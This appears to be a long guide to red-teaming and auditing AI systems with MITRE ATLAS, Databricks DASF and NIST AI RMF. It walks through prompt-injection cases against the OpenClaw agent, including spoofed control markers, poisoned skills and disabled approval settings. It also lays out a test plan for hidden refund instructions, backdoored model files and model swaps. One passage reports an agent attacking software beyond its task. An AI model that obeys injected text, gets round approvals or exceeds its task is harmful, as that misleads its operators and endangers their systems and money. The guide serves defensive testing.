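In autumn 2025 MITRE began to grade each technique by the evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity:

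- **Feasible:** The technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** It has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized:** A real attacker has used it in a real incident.

Testers with ten days can't try everything, and these levels help them choose an order. They would first remove the techniques that don't apply, using ATLAS's tags for platforms such as predictive, generative or agentic AI. They would then start with the Realized techniques, because a client will find it hard to explain a breach by a method that criminals had already used elsewhere. After those, they would try the Demonstrated techniques and then the Feasible ones.

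That order needs some judgement, because the field measures recorded evidence, not difficulty. Researching a target through technical blogs is easy, but MITRE rates it as only Feasible because MITRE has no stronger evidence of it on record. Testers should also move a technique up the list if it could do unusual damage. A bank, for example, should test a Feasible attack on its payment agent before a Realized one that reveals which model it uses.

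### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people connect to chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can read web pages, run commands and use its users' other accounts. Users can add extensions, called skills, from an online marketplace. MITRE (2026) published an investigation of the software on 9 February, covering four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February. The table matches MITRE's summary of each case to techniques in ATLAS.

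| Case | What happened | Matching techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read passwords for connected services in a configuration file, and gave the agent orders by chat until it yielded full control of its container | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; LLM Prompt Injection: Direct; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
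| Poisoned skill | Researchers shared a skill containing a hidden prompt that made the agent run their code on the user's computer | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software; LLM Prompt Injection |
| One-click takeover | A link on a malicious page reached the agent's local gateway, changed its settings and broke out of its sandbox | User Execution: Malicious Link; Modify AI Agent Configuration; Escape to Host |
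| Remote control | A web page imitated the special markers that OpenClaw uses to control the model, and the agent ran a script that planted instructions in its own future prompts | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; AI Agent Tool Invocation; AI Agent Context Poisoning |

The last case, from the security company HiddenLayer, shows why the mapping is useful. Splitting the attack into techniques reveals at least three places where a defence could have stopped it, which helps an engineer more than the summary "a web page hacked the agent". OpenClaw could have kept the page's text from passing as control markers, required approval before running the script, or prevented the script from altering later prompts. Once the script had altered those prompts, the attacker could send the agent new commands from a remote server.

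The attackers got in by four different routes but soon used some of the same techniques. MITRE drew the attacks as one graph and found that the common techniques included prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques that attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques". A defence at a chokepoint can block several routes at once, so testing a chokepoint is more useful than testing any single route.

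MITRE recommends human approval of tool use against several of the techniques, but in the one-click case, an attacker who had taken over the agent could turn off user confirmation by changing the configuration. Testers should therefore check whether the agent, or anyone who controls it, can change the approval setting. In February, MITRE had no mitigation for changes to the agent's configuration. Its table marked Modify AI Agent Configuration, malicious links and escapes to the host machine as "Still Under Investigation".

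Sundar's title overstates the evidence by calling the techniques the "likeliest", and MITRE likewise treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood. But researchers carried out all four attacks, and a technique may recur in four demonstrations within ten days simply because it interested researchers that month. All the techniques in MITRE's table are Demonstrated except supply-chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools, which are Realized because attackers had used them elsewhere. The investigation is strong evidence that these attacks work on widely available software, but it gives little indication of which one a company should expect next.

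The OpenClaw community's own *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates threats by likelihood and impact, and gives top priority to direct prompt injection, malicious skills and the theft of passwords by those skills. This broadly agrees with MITRE. But the project doesn't accept vulnerability reports about some problems, including exposure to the public internet and prompt injections that don't get past a security boundary. It would probably reject a report of MITRE's first case because the users had left their own control panels open, which is reasonable. But a company that made that mistake would still have lost its passwords, so a company's testers should examine how it has installed the software, including problems that the developer wouldn't accept as bugs.

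### From a case to a test plan

A red team has to write its own test plan from an ATLAS case. For example, it can base a test of the broadband company's refund assistant on HiddenLayer's attack.

1. **Choose a case with a similar weakness.** The assistant isn't OpenClaw, doesn't browse the web and has no skills to install. It does read attachments from strangers, and it can move money. HiddenLayer's case fits because untrusted text led to the use of a tool. The one-click attack depended on OpenClaw's local gateway, so the team drops it but keeps the question about who can change the approval setting.
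2. **Write out the chain.** For each step, the team notes what had to be true for it to work. HiddenLayer's attack needed an agent that could read the page, mistake text for control markers, run a script without approval, alter its own future prompts and reach an outside server. MITRE's Attack Flow, a tool that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page describes, turns evidence from an incident into a connected diagram like this.
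3. **Find the equivalent of each step.** The table below does this for the refund assistant. If a step has no equivalent, the team confirms that and moves on.
4. **Start where the paths meet.** Here that is the refund tool. If the payment system pays out whenever the assistant asks, every route to the assistant is dangerous. If an employee has to approve each payment in a separate program, most of the routes lose their value. The team then works back towards the entry points, taking the more mature techniques first.
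5. **Decide what to record.** For each step, the team writes down what counts as success and what the company's monitoring should show. It also decides what to do when a step fails.

| Step in HiddenLayer's attack | Equivalent in the refund assistant | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a malicious web page | The assistant reads a customer's attachment | Hide a refund instruction in an attachment |
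| Text imitates control markers | Text imitates the format of the developer's instructions | Copy that format into the attachment |
| The agent runs a script without approval | The assistant uses the refund tool | Try to get £50 paid without an employee's approval |
| The script changes future prompts | The assistant writes ticket notes that it reads in later sessions | Plant an instruction in a note and open a new session |
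| The agent takes orders from a remote server | None, if the assistant can't reach the internet | Confirm that outgoing connections fail |

If the model ignores the hidden instruction, a team that stops there won't learn whether the refund tool is safe. Under the last part of step 5, the team should record that the attack failed, put the assistant into the state the attack would have produced, and continue testing, because a hidden instruction may work on a later model or when a more skilled attacker writes it.

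MITRE is working on ready-made versions of such tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The supporting code lets testers swap in different models, and MITRE plans to connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating simulated attacks. This should save time on the routine parts, but somebody who knows the target will still have to do step 3.

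### Growth in agent techniques

Version 5.0.0, which MITRE dates to September 2025 and others to October, was the first release with techniques aimed specifically at AI agents. MITRE developed them with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and the two organisations adapted entries from Zenity's existing open-source catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. MITRE's release notes list 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, although Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 14. The additions include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and sending data out through its tools. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a search of older test reports needs both names.

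Zenity contributed again to ATLAS in the first update of 2026. One technique, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages that lure an agent into clicking a link or copying malicious code. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning covers harmful content that an attacker leaves where an agent's tools will find it. Another technique, AI Service API, came from the SesameOp case, in which a backdoor received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. On the network, that traffic could look like ordinary use of an AI service. MITRE says it then found seven more techniques in the OpenClaw investigation.

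Many of the other additions came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter credit 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks. The phase that ended with the April 2026 updates produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

The banks' involvement is reassuring, because they have to defend themselves and have no agent security product to sell. Zenity sells one and benefits when buyers worry about the attacks it helped to name. Its illustration of clickbait, in which a purchasing agent obeys hidden instructions on a supplier's page, is hypothetical. This is a reason to check a technique's maturity level before accepting a vendor's account of how urgent it is, but not to distrust the techniques themselves, which a tester can try.

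### Frequency and publication

A case study shows that an attack is possible, so a team can cite HiddenLayer's case to an engineer who doubts that a web page could take control of an agent. But ATLAS, like OWASP's incident counts, doesn't include the total number of systems in use, so the team can't use it to estimate what share of agents this happens to.

Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a more useful kind of analysis, which compared the techniques that a whole population of malicious actors asked AI for help with. This comparison showed that growth was concentrated among actors doing some of the most harmful work, such as moving from one machine to another inside a network. The study covers attacks carried out with AI, so it can't supply the missing frequencies for attacks on AI systems. But a company that hosts thousands of agents could analyze its own logs in a similar way.

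An attack can also become an ATLAS case study only if somebody notices it and is willing to describe it. Security researchers gain attention by publishing, while a company that has lost customer data usually has good reason to keep the details private. OpenClaw was also easy to study because anyone could download it and read the code. ATLAS therefore probably has too many ingenious attacks on open software and too few simple ones, such as an employee copying a model they should not have had access to.

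The poisoned skill shows how a published case can mislead readers about the scale of an attack. The researchers exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's API, and the skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. This is good evidence that a download count can't establish trust, but the figure doesn't measure how many computers criminals had compromised, because the skill was a proof of concept.

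MITRE runs an incident-sharing database and asks organisations to report attacks to it. More reports from victims would correct some of this imbalance. For now, testers should add their client's incidents and near misses to what they take from ATLAS.

### Remaining gaps for agents

Any review of MITRE ATLAS from before autumn 2025 is now out of date. Until then, it was fair to call threats from agents "poorly defined, if not entirely invisible", as Zenity does. That October, MITRE added the tactic Lateral Movement, describing agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. The catalogue now has techniques for attacking an agent's memory, tools, configuration and passwords.

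Some tactic definitions don't yet cover newer techniques, though. In the July release, MITRE still describes Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software", such as a malware detector. Its OpenClaw report lists changes to an agent's configuration under that tactic, even though the attacker makes them to disable the agent's own protections. The definition of Persistence gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as examples but doesn't mention instructions planted in an agent's memory. A newcomer searching by tactic could look in the wrong place, but this is a minor fault that MITRE could fix with a few sentences.

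Some ATLAS users also rely on outdated mappings. OpenClaw's threat model maps its threats to nine techniques, none of them from the newer agent set. It lists bypassing command approval under Craft Adversarial Data, a technique for preparing inputs that fool a model, so a defender who looked up that entry would find little about approval settings. Teams with older mappings should redo them before drawing conclusions about what ATLAS lacks.

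A larger gap is that ATLAS is designed to catalogue the actions of adversaries. All 16 tactic definitions begin with what "the adversary" is doing, but an agent can cause harm without one. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the limits of its task without anyone having tricked it. An analyst could treat the agent itself as the adversary, but its target would often be ordinary software, for which ATT&CK is the better catalogue. A company worried about agents that exceed their instructions would need tests like the institute's even if ATLAS added more techniques.

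### Uses in tests and audits

In an application pentest, ATLAS supplies attack ideas and standard names, while OWASP's guides supply the method. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks recommends ATLAS for threat modelling. Its *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) says that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

ATLAS can't serve as an audit standard because it sets no requirements for companies to meet. *MITRE ATLAS*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, warns that ATLAS isn't a complete control framework or a compliance programme. An auditor can still use ATLAS technique numbers to check what a red team tried, or ask why a threat model leaves out an attack that criminals have already used.

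Zenity suggests that organisations could assess their maturity partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques that they have matched to monitoring controls. This percentage is easy to inflate, because a company can write a weak alert for each technique or decide that the difficult ones aren't relevant. It also changes as ATLAS adds techniques. A company that had covered 80 of the 84 techniques that Vectra AI counted in November 2025 would have scored 95%. The same 80 would be only 79% of the 101 techniques in the May release, although the company's defences hadn't changed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has met a similar problem with ATT&CK, where teams colour in a chart of the techniques they can detect, and it now offers a way to measure how deep and effective that detection is.

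ATLAS is more helpful in a platform test, where testers have to consider what an intruder would do after getting in. Its definition of Lateral Movement lists the likely next targets, including model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines. For each system, testers can check which accounts can reach it and what those accounts are allowed to change.

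## Inspection of MLOps platforms with Databricks DASF

Testers can compare the client's platform with the risks and controls in the Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) to check whether components such as the model registry or notebook server are well protected. ATLAS can help testers predict where an intruder would go inside a platform, but it doesn't describe how those components should be protected.

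### Parts of a platform that prompts don't reach

Suppose the broadband company uses one platform to run its support assistant, a fraud detector and a model that predicts which customers will leave. A tester could chat with the assistant for two weeks and learn nothing about the fraud detector's training data or the program that deploys new versions of each model. An intruder with the password for the account that runs this program could replace all three models in one night. The assistant might still seem to work normally, and the company might not notice until its fraud losses rose.

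| Part | What it is | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The records a model learns from | Relabel fraudulent payments as normal |
| Notebooks | Documents in which data scientists write and run code, often with direct access to data | Copy customer records or find passwords in old code |
| Pipelines | Scheduled programs that prepare data and train models | Add a line of code that runs every night |
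| Model registry | The store of model versions, with a record of which one is in use | Swap the approved model for another |
| Serving endpoints | The addresses to which applications send requests | Copy a model by querying it many times |
| Stored credentials | Passwords and keys for databases and other services | Move on to systems outside the platform |
| Separation of teams or customers | The permissions and network boundaries between them | Read or change someone else's data and models |

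Poor separation is most damaging at a company that hosts models for several clients, because a break-in at one client can expose the others.

### Components, risks and controls in version 2.0

DASF dates from 2024. *Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) Version 1.1* by Khawaja, Pamulapati and Albano (2024), released that September, already had the basic structure of components, risks and controls. In February 2025 Databricks released version 2.0, which added seven risks and five controls. This version divides an AI system into 12 components with a total of 62 risks, and numbers its controls from DASF 1 to DASF 64. Version 3.0 followed in March 2026 and added a thirteenth component for agents.

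| Stage | Components | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data operations | Raw data; data preparation; datasets; catalogue and governance | 20 | 1.10: nobody logs who reads the data |
| Model operations | Algorithms; evaluation; models; model management | 15 | 7.1: a model contains a backdoor or malicious code |
| Deployment and serving | Requests to the model; responses from it | 19 | 10.2: someone alters the model's output on its way to the user |
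| Operations and platform | Machine learning operations; platform security | 8 | 12.4: an employee gains access to private data or models |
| Agents (version 3.0) | Agentic AI | 35 | 13.1: an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory |

DASF briefly describes each risk, lists controls for it and notes which kinds of model it affects, such as traditional predictive models or language models that search documents. It also labels each control by the effort it takes on Databricks' own product. By those labels, 16 of the 64 controls in version 2.0 are on by default, 12 are settings the customer has to configure, and 35 need more work to implement. The remaining control is staff training.

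Databricks drew the risks from its customers' questions, security reviews of their deployments, workshops and surveys. This is a good way to learn what goes wrong on ordinary company platforms, but it provides no figures on how often each problem occurs. The number of risks in a group isn't a guide to its importance, since platform security has only seven, yet a failure there can undermine everything built on the platform. Version 2.0 also leaves out several known kinds of attack, including evasion attacks and side-channel attacks (which extract secrets from physical traces such as timing or power use).

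Some of the links between risks and controls in DASF are weak. For label flipping, in which an attacker changes the labels on training data, the catalogue recommends access control and encryption, but encryption won't stop an employee who already has permission to edit the labels. For the lack of penetration testing, it recommends an incident response team, while the control that covers penetration testing appears under a different risk. Testers should treat the listed controls as a first draft and check how each one would stop the attack.

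### The agent extension in version 3.0

The newest component divides its risks into three parts. Risks 13.1 to 13.15 concern the agent's memory, planning and interactions with other agents. The other 20 concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Ten of these arise on the server that offers a tool and ten in the client software that connects the agent to it. *Agentic AI Security* (Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues) announced the extension, which adds six controls and brings the totals to 97 risks and 73 controls.

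For a platform tester, the most useful idea in DASF is "Discovery and Traversal". An agent searching for an answer will try whatever data and tools it can reach, so its user may in effect receive the agent's permissions. In Databricks' example, an agent has access to sales figures and restricted personnel data. An employee allowed to see only the sales figures asks how executive pay affects profit margins, and the agent retrieves the restricted pay data and includes it in a summary.

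This case is a plain permissions failure, although Databricks presents it as the "lethal trifecta", a term for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted text and can act on the outside world. The term doesn't really fit because nobody planted any text and the agent only answered a question. Databricks also describes a fix that would be enough on its own. The agent looks up data under the identity of the person asking, so the personnel tool returns nothing. Testers can check this in minutes by logging in as a junior employee and asking about executive pay. For cases where an outsider does plant text, a separate Databricks guide describes nine layers of control over data access, input and outgoing traffic.

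Anyone citing the extension should be careful with its numbers. Databricks says version 2.0 has 67 controls, although that document lists 64, and one passage refers to "seven" new controls but numbers only six. A more serious problem is that DASF 66, "Use Human-in-the-loop feedback", has two meanings. In one place it means that a person approves a risky action before the agent takes it, but in the detailed list it means collecting users' feedback on the application. A company could add a thumbs-up button and report that it has implemented DASF 66 while its agent issues refunds without human approval. Findings should give the version and number, as with OWASP and ATLAS entries, and for DASF they should also state what the control means.

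### One risk, from component to check

Risk 7.1, a backdoored or "Trojaned" model, belongs to the models component. The risk arises when a company downloads a model from the internet or pays an outsider to train one, and the file contains hidden code that sends data out once the model runs. Databricks lists nine controls for it, including limits on who can bring in models, scans for malicious code, isolation and audit logs. The last, DASF 56, restricts outgoing connections from models and is a good one to test because it should still work when the scan has missed malicious code.

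The testers can check DASF 56 on the broadband company's platform as follows:

1. They read the network policy for the serving endpoints and note which outside addresses it allows. If the list includes a public file-sharing site, an attacker could send data there without breaking any rule.
2. They build a harmless model that sends a random code to their own server when it loads. They run it first on a machine with open internet access, to confirm that the code arrives.
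3. They deploy the model by the company's normal route, in a test environment with the same network policy as the live one.
4. They check their server for the code. They then repeat the test with a cloud storage account of their own, because DASF 56 should block direct access to cloud storage too.
5. They ask the company's security staff whether they noticed either attempt.

If a scanner rejects the model at step 3, the testers should record the rejection as a successful defence, then ask the company to let the model through anyway so they can test the network policy. The trial on an open machine in step 2 keeps the testers from mistaking a bug in their own model for a working defence.

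Testers also need to know whether control DASF 56 is available to the client. In version 2.0, Databricks linked it to instructions for customers on AWS and Azure, but not on Google Cloud.

### The test procedure

Databricks describes a four-step procedure. A team identifies the business use, decides which kind of model it involves, enters both in a spreadsheet called the compendium along with the datasets and the people responsible, and reviews the list of controls that the spreadsheet produces. The procedure helps a team choose controls for a system it is building, but it doesn't include checking whether those controls work. A tester can use the same material in a different order.

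1. **Draw the architecture.** The testers interview staff and draw every place where data, code or models move from one system to another, with the account that moves them. They then compare the drawing with the machines on the company's cloud bill, because staff forget old servers but the cloud provider keeps charging for them.
2. **Select the components.** The broadband company doesn't train language models from scratch, so the risks of doing so drop out. The fraud detector is a predictive model, and the assistant searches documents and calls a commercial model. If the company lets the assistant issue refunds, the testers add the agent component.
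3. **List the risks.** The compendium will still produce a long list. The testers put risks that could affect several models first, followed by those that would do serious harm to one.
4. **Inspect the settings.** With an account that can read everything and change nothing, the testers export permissions, network rules, log settings and the history of model releases. They also search notebooks for passwords.
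5. **Attack the controls that matter most.** From an ordinary employee's account, they try to do what those controls should prevent.

Databricks ranks the controls for each risk from the edge of the network inwards, so logins and network restrictions come before permissions on particular data. That order suits a company concerned about outside attackers. Testers simulating a disgruntled data scientist should start from the end of the list, because that person has already logged in.

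Part of step 4 can run automatically. Databricks offers customers a Security Analysis Tool that continually compares a workspace's settings with the company's recommendations. The tool saves testers a lot of reading, but it covers only the Databricks platform, so an old server elsewhere in the cloud account won't show up.

For the broadband company, steps 4 and 5 might look like this:

| Control | Inspection | Attack |
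|---|---|---|
| DASF 5: access to data | List the accounts that can change the fraud detector's training data | As an analyst, try to relabel a payment in a copy of that data |
| DASF 10: earlier versions of data | Confirm that the platform keeps old versions, and for how long | Damage the copy, then ask staff to find the change and undo it |
| DASF 29: approval of new models | List the accounts that can put a model into service | As a data scientist, try to release a model without approval |
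| DASF 33: stored credentials | Search notebooks and job settings for passwords | With the client's agreement, try a password from a notebook and see what it opens |
| DASF 55: audit logs | Check what the platform logs and who can delete the records | Ask staff to reconstruct the other attacks from the logs |

### From inspection to red teaming

Testers inspect a platform to learn its settings, and they red-team it by trying to do something that those settings should forbid. The third row of the table shows this difference most clearly.

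Suppose only two engineers and one automatic release job have permission to put a model into service, but all 25 data scientists can edit the script that the job runs. Using an ordinary data scientist's account in the test environment, a tester adds one line to the script. That night the job replaces the fraud detector with the testers' copy. The log records the change under the job's name, so it looks like every other release and nobody investigates.

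Each setting was defensible on its own, and an inspector checking them one at a time could have passed them all. The attack worked because anyone who could edit the script could, in practice, replace the model. The company can fix this by requiring a second person to approve changes to the script and an engineer to approve each model before the job releases it.

The wording of a risk in DASF often shows how to assess it. Several entries describe something missing, such as incident response or data access logs, which an inspector can usually check by asking for the plan or the logs. Others describe something an attacker does, such as poisoning a dataset or stealing a model, and a list of settings isn't enough to assess those.

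The contract should treat inspection and attacks as separate stages, because attacks can cause damage. The testers should work on copies of data and models, mark everything they create, and agree with the company on how to restore the original state. Nobody should retrain a live fraud detector on data that testers have poisoned. Inspection should come first because it is cheaper and can find simple flaws, such as an endpoint with no login, that make an elaborate attack unnecessary.

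DASF gives little guidance on carrying out attacks. Databricks describes its own red teaming in an appendix, but most of it concerns adversarial prompts and images. One paragraph covers the supply chain, meaning the data, libraries and tools a company gets from others. There, Databricks compares the work to conventional penetration testing and suggests tampering with datasets, inserting malicious code into libraries and compromising development tools, but doesn't explain how. For this part of a platform test, the client needs testers with experience of ordinary network intrusions.

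### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over many computers. By default, anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's control interface over the network could run programs on the cluster without a password. Ray's developer, Anyscale, regarded this as intended behaviour because it expected customers to keep Ray on a private network, but many didn't. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed clusters for at least seven months. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency and had access to database passwords and keys for other services. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to attack other clusters.

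The DASF controls for risk 12.7, initial access, include a login with a second factor (DASF 1), a list of permitted network addresses (DASF 3) and a private connection (DASF 4). Any one of them, applied to the cluster, would have kept strangers out. Updating software (DASF 63) would not have helped in 2024, because Anyscale didn't consider the behaviour a bug and had issued no patch. Storing passwords properly (DASF 33) would have helped only in part, because an attacker who controls a job can read whatever the job can read. The company also has to limit what each job's account can open.

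However, the controls would have worked only on clusters that the security team knew about. A research group can start a Ray cluster on a cloud account in an afternoon, and a strict login on the company's main AI platform does not protect that cluster. Checking the cloud bill in step 1 is therefore a better defence against this attack than most of the 64 controls.

### Malicious model files

In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face's public site. Many used pickle, a Python file format that can run code when someone opens the file. One model gave a remote server control of any computer that loaded it. JFrog suspected that researchers might have uploaded this one, but criminals could have used the same method.

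This matches DASF's description of risk 7.1 almost exactly, and the listed controls would have helped. Scanning would have caught many of the files, but not all of them. A year later, ReversingLabs found two malicious models, compressed in an unusual way, that Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged. Isolation and outgoing network restrictions are more dependable because they don't require anyone to recognise the malicious code.

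The mapping has a gap, though. Data scientists usually test a downloaded model in a notebook first, and any malicious code in it runs there. Databricks describes DASF 56 as a restriction on outgoing traffic from the computers that serve finished models. DASF 62 covers outgoing traffic more broadly, but version 2.0 links it only to agents with too much freedom, not to malicious models. A tester who checked the nine controls for risk 7.1 could therefore find every serving endpoint locked down without ever testing the notebook.

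The test with the harmless model should therefore start in a notebook, on the same kind of machine that data scientists use. A company can also remove much of the danger by refusing pickle files and accepting only formats that store weights without code, such as safetensors.

### Databricks' interest in the framework

Databricks calls its controls "platform-agnostic" and says a company can implement them on any data and AI platform. In the same document, it says it did the work mostly for its own customers. Databricks' more recent *Security framework for AI agents* calls DASF "vendor-agnostic" and then explains how two Databricks products deliver that kind of security.

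The control descriptions are largely about Databricks products. Five of them, DASF 38 to 41 and DASF 50, describe how Databricks runs its own business, including its incident response team, its staff's access to customers' data and its security certificates. A customer can implement these only by buying from Databricks or a company with similar practices. Three of the six new agent controls, DASF 68 to 70, involve hosting MCP servers on Databricks or connecting to them through it. Coverage was uneven even for Databricks customers, since 14 of the 64 controls in version 2.0 had no instructions for Google's cloud.

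The catalogue turns into advertising in a few places. One recommended control for supply-chain risk (DASF 27) is to train a large language model from scratch, which Databricks promises will give an advantage over the competition. This would avoid the risk of downloading a bad model, but very few companies could justify the cost, and Databricks sells the means to do it. A product marketing manager co-wrote version 1.1 with two other people.

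In Databricks' defence, the framework is free, and the compendium matches its entries to standards from NIST, MITRE, OWASP and others. For some risks it also lists tools from other companies. Veuve and colleagues credit reviewers and contributors at companies including Atlassian and Experian. Databricks also argues, reasonably, for keeping everything on one platform because staff tend to skip security controls when they have to copy data and models between systems. However, it says little about the risk that one stolen administrator password could expose everything on that platform.

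The bias affects the controls much more than the risks. Missing access logs are dangerous on any platform, and a rival vendor would have little reason to leave them off its own list. A buyer can therefore use the list of risks with some confidence but should ask, for each control, whether a cheaper or simpler measure would achieve the same thing. Auditors should also note Databricks' warning in the compendium that implementing a control doesn't guarantee compliance with any regulation.

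### Use on other platforms

A team that doesn't use Databricks can keep the risks and rewrite each control as a result that someone can test. "Turn on Egress Control" means nothing on another platform, but "a model can't contact an address that we haven't approved" means the same everywhere. The team then finds the local mechanism, names the person responsible for it and writes the check. For a platform that a company has assembled from open-source tools on rented cloud computers, the result might look like this:

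| Control | Databricks' version | Result to test | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASF 5: access to data | Unity Catalog, its permissions system | People can open only the data their job requires | Permissions on the database and cloud storage |
| DASF 33: stored credentials | Databricks Secrets | No password appears in code or notebooks | A separate password store, such as AWS Secrets Manager |
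| DASF 40: the vendor's staff | Databricks employees have no access by default | Nobody outside the team can open data without leaving a record | The same rule for the cloud provider's staff and the company's own administrators |
| DASF 56: outgoing connections | Egress Control | A model can't contact an unapproved address | Firewall rules for both notebooks and serving machines |
| DASF 68: tool servers for agents | MCP servers that Databricks manages | An agent can use only approved tools | An internal list of approved servers, which the network enforces |

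The 16 controls that Databricks turns on by default need the most attention, because on a home-made platform nobody has turned them on. For example, Databricks automatically records data lineage (DASF 11), which shows where each dataset came from and what happened to it. A company with separate tools for storage, training and serving may have three partial records that don't connect, so an investigator tracing a poisoned dataset could lose the trail whenever the data moves between tools. Testers should pick one live model and ask the team to trace it back to its original data. If that takes a week, the delay is worth reporting even if each tool has good settings.

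The main alternative from a competitor is Snowflake's Data-Model-Agent security framework. Snowflake's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise Starts with the Data* argues that companies must govern agents where their data and controls already are. Snowflake sells a platform for this, so it has the same commercial interest as Databricks. Comparing the two frameworks is still useful because a control that both competitors recommend is less likely to be included merely to sell a product.

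## Records in compliance audits with the NIST AI RMF

A platform test might show that, on the day of the test, no data scientist at the broadband company could put a model into service without an engineer's approval. A compliance auditor would also want to know about every other release that year. The auditor asks whether the company has a process for approving models, whether its staff follow it, and whether the company can prove that they do. If the head of data science says staff always follow the process, that may well be true, but the auditor needs records to support it.

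Auditors judge the design of a control separately from its operation. A rule that lets engineers approve their own models is badly designed even if everyone obeys it. A well-designed rule can still fail in operation, for example if an engineer approves releases without opening them. The best evidence of operation is a record made at the time, such as a release log with names and dates. Approvals written up after the fact, the week before the audit, are much weaker evidence.

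The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) helps an auditor decide which records to ask for.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023. Its core is a list of 72 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories. Each is a sentence describing something that is true of a well-run organisation, for example that it has a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems. NIST groups the outcomes into four functions:

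| Function | Outcomes | What the organisation does | A record at the broadband company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Sets policies and responsibilities | A policy that names who may approve a new AI system |
| Map | 18 | Describes each system, its purpose and what could go wrong | A page stating that the assistant reads customers' attachments and can issue refunds |
| Measure | 22 | Tests and monitors the risks identified under Map | The refund test, with its 300 attempts |
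| Manage | 13 | Decides what to do about the results, and does it | A decision to postpone the refund feature |

Govern applies all the time, while the company repeats the other three for each system and after each major change. An auditor should pay particular attention to how the functions connect. If the Map page doesn't mention attachments, testers who rely on it won't plan an attack through one. Their Measure records will then look complete even though the testers missed the most obvious route to the refund tool.

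### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular technology or use. NIST published the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) in July 2024. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including invented facts, leaks of private data and help with chemical or biological weapons. It also suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to an outcome in the main framework.

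Nine of those actions belong to Measure 2.7, the outcome on security and resilience. One is to red-team the system against attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. Another is to verify that fine-tuning hasn't weakened the safeguards, which the small provider of the chemistry model would need to do. The most useful for an auditor is to measure how often the organisation carries out the recommendations from its security checks, since a company that fixes a tenth of the findings from four pentests a year has a bigger problem than one that fixes everything from a single test.

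Some of the nine actions, such as surveying users about whether generated content seems authentic, have little to do with attacks. The actions are suggestions, so a company can leave out those that don't fit, but it should record why. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the company skipped an action on purpose or overlooked it.

### From Measure 2.7 to a file of records

Measure 2.7 says that an organisation should have evaluated and documented the security and resilience of its AI system, "as identified in the Map function". NIST doesn't specify what the documents should contain. For the broadband company's refund assistant, an auditor could reasonably ask for six records:

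| Record | What it contains | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The version of the model, prompt, tools and filters, and any routes left out | Do customers now use the same version? |
| Test plan | The £50 goal, 30 attack texts, number of runs and definition of success | Does its date come before the results? |
| Results | 12 refund requests in 300 attempts, with a log of each | Do the logs add up to the summary? |
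| Decision | The manager who postponed the launch, and the reasons | Does company policy let that manager decide? |
| Fix | A change that makes the payment system wait for an employee's approval | Did the change reach the live system? |
| Retest | The same attacks on the new version, and some new ones | Did someone other than the engineer who made the fix run it? |

The auditor should look in the retest record for both the number of refund requests and the number of payments. The original test counted a success whenever the assistant requested the refund. The fix doesn't change the model, so the retest might find 13 requests in another 300 attempts, but no payments. A summary that reports "0 successful attacks" would be true if success now means a payment, but it would hide that the model is as easy to fool as before and that the company's money depends on an employee reading each request.

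The file therefore needs a second decision, in which somebody accepts the remaining risk. This falls under Manage, where NIST lists four responses to a serious risk: reduce, transfer, avoid or accept it. A good acceptance names the person, gives the reasons and sets a date or event for reviewing the decision. "Accepted by the AI team" is of little use to an auditor because no individual is accountable.

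Auditors should trace records in both directions. Following a finding from the test report to the fix and retest shows whether the company fixes the problems it finds. But a system that nobody tested has no report to follow, so auditors also have to start from the systems in use, for example by choosing a model from the live servers and asking for its test plan.

A file like this contains working attacks, so it is dangerous to leave unsecured. The company can keep the attack texts in a restricted folder, where the auditor can read them, and put only the summary and log references in the main file.

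### What the AI RMF leaves open

The AI RMF is voluntary. NIST does not certify anyone against it, so a vendor that advertises itself as "NIST AI RMF certified" has, at best, a favourable opinion from a private firm. The framework also does not prescribe any attacks. The Profile names several, but it does not specify how to carry them out, how many times to try them or what success rate is too high.

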